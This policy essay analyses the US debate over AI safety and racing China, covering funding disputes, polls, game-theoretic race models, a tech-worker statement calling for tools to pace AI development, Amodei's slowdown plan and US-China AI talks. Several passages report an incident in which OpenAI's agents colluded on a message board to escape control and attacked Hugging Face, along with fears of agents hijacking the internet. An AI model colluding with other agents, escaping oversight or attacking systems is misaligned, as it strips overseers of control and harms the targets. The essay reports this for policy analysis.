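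Sacks made his charge less than four weeks after Open Philanthropy removed "risks" from the name of its AI programme and described itself as strongly in favour of technology. He also attacked Anthropic, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly for staying ahead of China. In 2026 the administration called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" of its models. Sacks objected to the funders and their aims, which careful wording did not change.

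OpenAI also put pressure on its critics through Musk's lawsuit over its conversion from a nonprofit. In 2025 it used the case to subpoena documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him with a subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the California safety bill SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was behind it. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, which gives the question about funding some basis, but it is harder to see what messages about a state bill had to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI chose these groups for what they had done to OpenAI, so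 the episode is weak evidence of whether talk of American leadership would have spared them.

Two articles in 2026 revived the charge of a coordinated network. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology news site, reprinted an essay from the magazine Compact which says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism distributed $1.25 billion in 2025. That total is plausible given how much Coefficient alone directed that year, but Manifund estimates that less than half of Coefficient's money went to AI safety.

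The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the more specific accusation that effective altruists had orchestrated a crisis out of the Hugging Face breach to win a government slowdown of AI. Its evidence consists of past jobs, shared donors, accounts on an effective altruism forum, a marriage and former relationships among the people who investigated or publicised the breach. It also looked at Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. It found that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted the warning.

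Several of its details don't survive a check:

- It says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He was one of its founders, but Anthony Aguirre is chief executive and Max Tegmark is president.
- It treats the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in amended form on 23 July, as part of the reaction to the breach. Roll Call had reported a month before that he was drafting a framework with provisions on frontier model safety.
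- It describes more than 1,200 agents colluding to escape. METR counted about 1,200 on the message board and about 700 in the attack.
- It links a former OpenAI researcher to Anthropic because he gave to a super PAC in the Public First network. Anthropic had given its $20 million on condition that none of it influenced federal elections.

The larger claim fails because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, so no donor can have planned it. Coxon clearly arranged his interview in advance, as people who resign in public often do, but that shows only that he planned it. The paper is right that many of the people who explained the breach to the public share funders. Redwood Research, which wrote one of the independent reports with METR, has received more than $70 million from Coefficient. Readers are entitled to know about that funding, and it would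 be a problem if the report's findings were wrong, but the paper doesn't claim they were.

The security think tanks do not appear in the Stanford Review's account, although Coefficient has funded several of them. Their language may have made them less tempting targets, but it is at least as likely that the Review left them out because they had played no part in publicising the breach.

### Congress and the open opponents

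The groups that opposed the race won nothing from the White House in this period. Their gains were in Congress, mostly after July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues for strong action on AI risks, reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi, an account by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares said he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but when he met with one representative that autumn and left the door open, at least six members came in to ask how much time they had and what they should do.

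An earlier MIRI convert was Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced him, and he then introduced a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. This is clearer evidence of influence than any for the leadership framing, but Casar is only one member of Congress, from what was then the minority party.

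A Senate subcommittee on homeland security held a hearing on "rogue AI" that autumn. The witnesses included Chris Painter, the president of METR, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A pseudonymous spectator, whose notes Mowshowitz quotes, thought that senators of both parties understood how AI that builds its own successors could become impossible to control. One senator asked whether the country should make that illegal. They worried about falling behind China but still thought rogue AI had to be stopped, even if this meant moving more slowly. One argued that a tightly controlled communist state would also stop once it met the same problems, while another replied that China has no concern for human life. The spectator was plainly delighted, but the senators' sympathetic questions did not commit them to vote for anything.

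The senators seemed to agree on stricter liability for developers and new legislation soon. That is closer to what the Center for AI Policy wanted in 2025 than to MIRI's draft treaty. The Stanford Review dates the disclosure of the breach to 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and said that the danger from advanced models was no longer theoretical. Members can easily introduce a bill, though. Obernolte and Trahan's framework would also have a drawback for safety groups, since it combines rules for frontier models with a federal override of many state AI laws.

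The breach gave these campaigners an audience, just as Mythos Preview had for people who wanted government testing. They were better placed to use it in one respect, because they had been predicting that AI systems would escape control and could now point to a case. Groups that had described the danger mainly as Chinese theft or enemy hackers had less to say about American AI agents attacking an American company without anyone's instructions.

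### What polls can and cannot show about the messages

Most Americans favored caution well before the breach. In a Gallup poll of more than 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, but both options required giving something up, which makes the result harder to dismiss than answers to a question about whether safety is good.

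FLI published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump cancelled the signing. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release to make sure they are safe, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Blocking a release is a much stronger measure than testing, but it drew more support with national security as the stated reason, as people who recommend the security framing would predict. However, the questions differ in other ways, Kahn gives neither the sample size nor the full wording, and FLI had an interest in the result.

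The Democratic pollster David Shor came closer to testing a message about China. He reported that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after his survey primed them to think about the risk from China. He also found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% thought the same of widespread job losses. thezvi quotes these results from Shor's social media posts, which don't describe the sample or give the question wording. If the results hold up, a politician can support strict rules without first winning the argument about China, and advocates who raise China in every submission may be doing it for officials rather than voters.

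None of these polls randomly assigned respondents to hear a safety argument, a security argument or an argument about beating China and then asked them all about the same bill, as a proper comparison would. In the nearest published experiment, which didn't compare these arguments, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias. That weakens one common reason for keeping quiet about extinction in a coalition with unions and children's charities, although it doesn't show that talking about extinction wins votes.

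Shor also asked how much AI mattered to people. Attention to AI grew as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before, but AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

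## Whether an American lead makes AI safer

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think a large American lead would itself make AI safer, while others think the effort to gain one is the main danger. Safety groups that promise to help America beat China may hold the first view, or they may only be choosing language that officials like.

### The case for being well ahead

The argument that an American lead makes AI safer is mostly about time. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers want, and a company in a hurry will skip some of the research and testing needed to find out. A country two years ahead of its rival could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but a country only a month ahead would lose its lead if it stopped for six months. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, has argued since leaving office that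 the United States needs to keep its lead.

The other part of the argument is about what the winner would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) before authoritarian states do. In a policy essay about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that political systems that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms for its use. Coefficient Giving's sentence about democracies keeping their advantage is a milder version of the same view.

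People who hold this view usually care a great deal about China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from restrictions on that access whether or not the restrictions made anyone safer.

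If a lead matters this much, safety rules that slowed American companies could do harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by "maybe 1-2%". This is a blogger's rough estimate, but even if it were several times too low, the effect would be small. The estimate covers only modest demands, though. Waiting a year before training a more capable model would reduce the lead far more, and the argument about time involves delays of that kind.

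A government with a lead may also choose not to slow down. In May 2026 Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason not to sign an order on voluntary testing, treating the lead as something to protect.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* shows how a lead could pay for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Their model has four main terms:

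- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
- Safety is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the AI works as intended if that team wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
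- Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium, meaning when no team gains by changing its own choice, is

safety = lead ÷ enmity,

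up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the difference in capability between the best team and the next best.

Suppose the United States has a capability of 0.7 and China 0.5, and each has an enmity of 0.5 towards the other. American safety is the lead of 0.2 divided by the enmity of 0.5, or 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

America can't be more careful because of the choices China faces. With a safety of 0.4, America scores 0.3. China can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make its chance of success just under 20%, worth just under 0.2. If China lets America win, there is a 40% chance that the American AI works. China values that outcome half as much as its own success, so losing is worth 0.2 and China gains nothing by taking more risk.

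If America raises its safety to 0.5, its score falls to 0.2. China can then win with a safety just under 0.3, which is worth nearly 0.3 to it, while an American win is worth only 0.25. China would therefore cut its precautions to get ahead, and America would have to cut its own in reply.

The table shows the chance of disaster for other values.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
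| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | None | 20% | 60% |

In the model, a longer lead makes disaster less likely at any level of enmity, as supporters of a lead would expect. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so a government could make things worse by extending its lead in a way that frightens its rival. If America's lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, its safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Export controls might have both effects, since they slow Chinese developers and may also convince Chinese leaders that America wants to hold their country back. Nobody has measured enmity between real governments on this scale, so the model can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

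Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. But they noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

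They acknowledged several simplifications. Enmity is the same for every team, the teams have either exact information or none, and each team chooses its level of safety once instead of adjusting it over years. The model also leaves out theft, which can erase a lead, and sabotage, which Hendrycks and his co-authors expect from any rival that falls behind. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, although in practice better control of an AI model can make it more useful. Every team also knows the true risk, so the model can't represent a government that thinks the danger is imaginary and sees no reason to use its lead to take precautions.

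In the American dispute, much depends on who counts as a team, because the formula uses the gap between the best team and the next best. If those are two American companies a few weeks apart, a long lead over China hardly helps, because the leading company is watching its American rival. The Institute for Progress thought in 2025 that American developers were racing one another in this way. If so, they would have to reach some agreement among themselves before they could use the national lead for safety.

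### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the reasons people give for racing and worked out what else would follow from them. The title refers to a Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission on China had recommended that year.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence makes sense only on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage large enough to overcome even a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The other is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They think that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

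The most immediate risk is war. If China understood that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, using hackers, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. America could avoid an attack only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race. If China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. The project would be hard to hide because satellites can see large data centres and spies can watch supply chains. China would expect to win only if the race were very close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

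*The Manhattan Trap* argues that an American lead long enough to allow time for safety work would also alarm China, while a race close enough to keep China calm would leave no time for that work. Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk that people lose control of the system. To gain a decisive advantage, a competitor would need its AI to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave researchers little time to work out how to control each new system.

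Finally, they dispute the claim that democracies would use the technology better. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic America would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia. But they argue that the company, project leader or security agency in charge of a superintelligence would be as far ahead of other Americans as of foreigners, and courts and elections might not restrain it. A secret, hurried project would also give the public no say in its design.

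*The Manhattan Trap* is much weaker against people who want a general technological lead and not superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. Most of the security think tanks wanted chip controls and safer data centres in 2025, and none asked for a crash programme. The paper's conclusion also depends on the military assumption. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, superintelligence is unlikely to bring a lasting monopoly, since Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow and America didn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* similarly says neither country can achieve true dominance. If these articles are right, there is less reason to race and less reason for a rival to attack.

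### Could both countries hold back?

Many people who dislike the AI race with China think it can't be avoided, because whatever China does, America is better off continuing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it's a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

They illustrate this with invented scores. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to race should also race, because it would get 1 instead of 0. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should hold back too, because it would get 10 instead of 2.

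With these scores, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance of the other side doing the same is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections under an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on how much a government would value having superintelligence alone. If the lone racer got 8 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one in three. If it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and racing would be the better choice however much the two governments trusted each other.

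The two also describe a case in which racing seems sensible. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and that a Chinese superintelligence would be equally disastrous whether or not China controlled it. A government concerned with its own survival would go ahead despite the danger to everyone. If it came to believe that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, it would stop for the same reason.

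*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) later used a mathematical model to support the view that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its co-author Anthony Aguirre is from the Future of Life Institute, which already wanted such a moratorium.

### Is China racing?

The strongest challenge to the 20% figure in that example comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies frontier AI risk. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that prioritizes long-term development.

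*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a fuller version of this argument. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the people who describe AI as a race for global dominance are mostly in the West. Several of the best-known would profit from the investment and light regulation that the story justifies. The paper concludes that the actual race to AGI is between companies mostly based in the United States.

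The commercial part of the argument has some evidence behind it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that as the story spread, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale, later helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the contracts aren't much evidence about China.

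The evidence about China is mixed. The notes to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cite a 1 trillion yuan investment plan from the Bank of China and a report that Beijing told its AI leaders not to travel to the United States. These suggest that China takes AI very seriously, but neither shows a state project to build superintelligence, because a country that wanted better factories and feared losing its experts would do the same.

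Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is compatible with some worry about China. A country that isn't racing today could start once it saw a rival close to a decisive advantage, and American talk of dominance might persuade it to. But the argument undermines the claim that America must hurry because China already is. It also fits the race model well, because if the real contest is between American companies, their own government could do more than any treaty to slow it.

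### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the statement asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. A day later, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

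The signatories asked for help building tools that would make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably made the statement easier to sign, since a person could support it while believing that development should continue at full speed for now.

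Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, the interest in tools to coordinate a slowdown makes the situation look more like a trust dilemma, because people who would race whatever their rivals did would have no use for such tools.

Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) names two nonprofits that supported the initiative, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode the year before, endorsed the same statement. Encode, a grantee of Jaan Tallinn's fund, has mostly worked on laws for AI companies, so its support doesn't show that any defence-minded group had changed its position.

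Allwork.Space does not name the think tanks that argued from security and American leadership among the supporters, but this isn't evidence that they refused. The Center for a New American Security, for example, takes no institutional positions. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists called for enforceable rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the American lead over China while asking for an open testing framework. Both groups' positions are consistent with either supporting or opposing a slowdown.

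### Amodei's essay

Amodei's position changed. Two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Amodei (2025) wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". On 12 September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, and he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned the attack into a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

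Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from. He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

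His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei says that some useful forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

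The second step addresses the weakness that the race model exposes in the argument for a lead. If American companies stopped racing one another, they could use a national lead to work on safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In the race model, these measures lengthen the lead that the agreement among companies lets them use for safety.

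Efforts to preserve an American lead could also increase enmity, and the Chinese reaction to Amodei's plan for an AI slowdown was hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the reaction to China's commerce ministry, while Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) attributes a very similar charge to the state newspaper Global Times. According to Exame, the newspaper accused Amodei of using safety to disguise an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American control of the technology. China has little reason to agree to a plan that asks it to accept both a slowdown and a permanent disadvantage. Exame also reports that Amodei described the possibility that China would not slow down as his proposal's hardest dilemma.

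Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed in *The Race to What?* (2026) that America couldn't simply stop while China continued. But he thought Amodei had mostly asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why anyone would expect America to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. The second question is close to Katzke and Futerman's, and Amodei's own fears about AI agents make it harder for him to answer.

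Trump rejected the slowdown the day after the essay appeared. Exame reports that he said America was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that whoever wins AI wins. In the trust dilemma, a government with this attitude values being the only winner above mutual restraint, so better inspections alone would not change its choice.

### The talks with China

Less than two weeks later, Trump agreed to talk to China about the risks. After Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council called it AI and expected the exchange "in November". Both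 governments said the talks would cover benefits as well as risks, and neither mentioned limiting development.

Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for each country to notify the other about incidents, but no comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

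Triolo also explained that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The United States had no such general requirement when the talks began, though Trump's Super Intelligence Force was soon considering one. The reporting requirement that safety groups had sought since 2024 may therefore become necessary for diplomacy.

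Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is difficult because America is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. His account is in some tension with the claim that there is no race, although a country can want to catch up in AI without pursuing superintelligence.

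On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The phrase was notable from a senior official discussing talks with China, because the AI Action Plan had left that concern out of frontier testing. Bessent also said the two countries should show how to combine competition with responsible leadership. His reported remarks included no commitment to slow down.

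### Evidence that could change minds

The measured gap between American and Chinese models would matter most to supporters of a lead. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If China is still only about six months behind, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated in March 2025, America can't take that long without falling behind unless it gets China to slow down too, so his third step becomes essential rather than desirable. If the gap were three years, America could take the time alone. The tenfold advantage in computing power doesn't show how large the gap is, because it measures what goes into the models and not how good they are.

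It would also help to know why the gap changes. Supporters of export controls should expect it to widen when chips become scarcer in China, so if Chinese developers kept pace anyway, that would be evidence against their view. Greg Casar expects Chinese models to slow down along with American ones. He would look wrong if Chinese progress stayed fast after an American company delayed its releases.

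Ó hÉigeartaigh's opponents would have a much stronger case about China's intentions if they could point to a Chinese state project to build superintelligence, particularly one that gathered scarce chips in a few secret sites. His own case would be stronger if China accepted limits on its most capable systems or required its companies to report loss of control. Statements from either government are weaker evidence because both have reasons to sound cooperative abroad.

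People who expect a treaty to fail usually doubt that anyone could verify it. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but countries won't let them see enough to learn their secrets. They think a treaty on superintelligence would be relatively easy to verify, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that do little ordinary civilian work. They acknowledge that inspections would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing.

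Two things have made their optimism harder to share. Companies now develop the most advanced models as commercial products, so an inspector can't easily tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one by looking at the building. And if progress comes increasingly from AI doing research, as Amodei says, some of the most important steps would be invisible to satellites. That makes his evaluators inside the companies more important, but Chinese and American companies would have the same reasons to distrust evaluators from the other country. In a useful trial, inspectors from both countries would check the same data centre and confirm the size of the model it had trained, without learning how it was trained.
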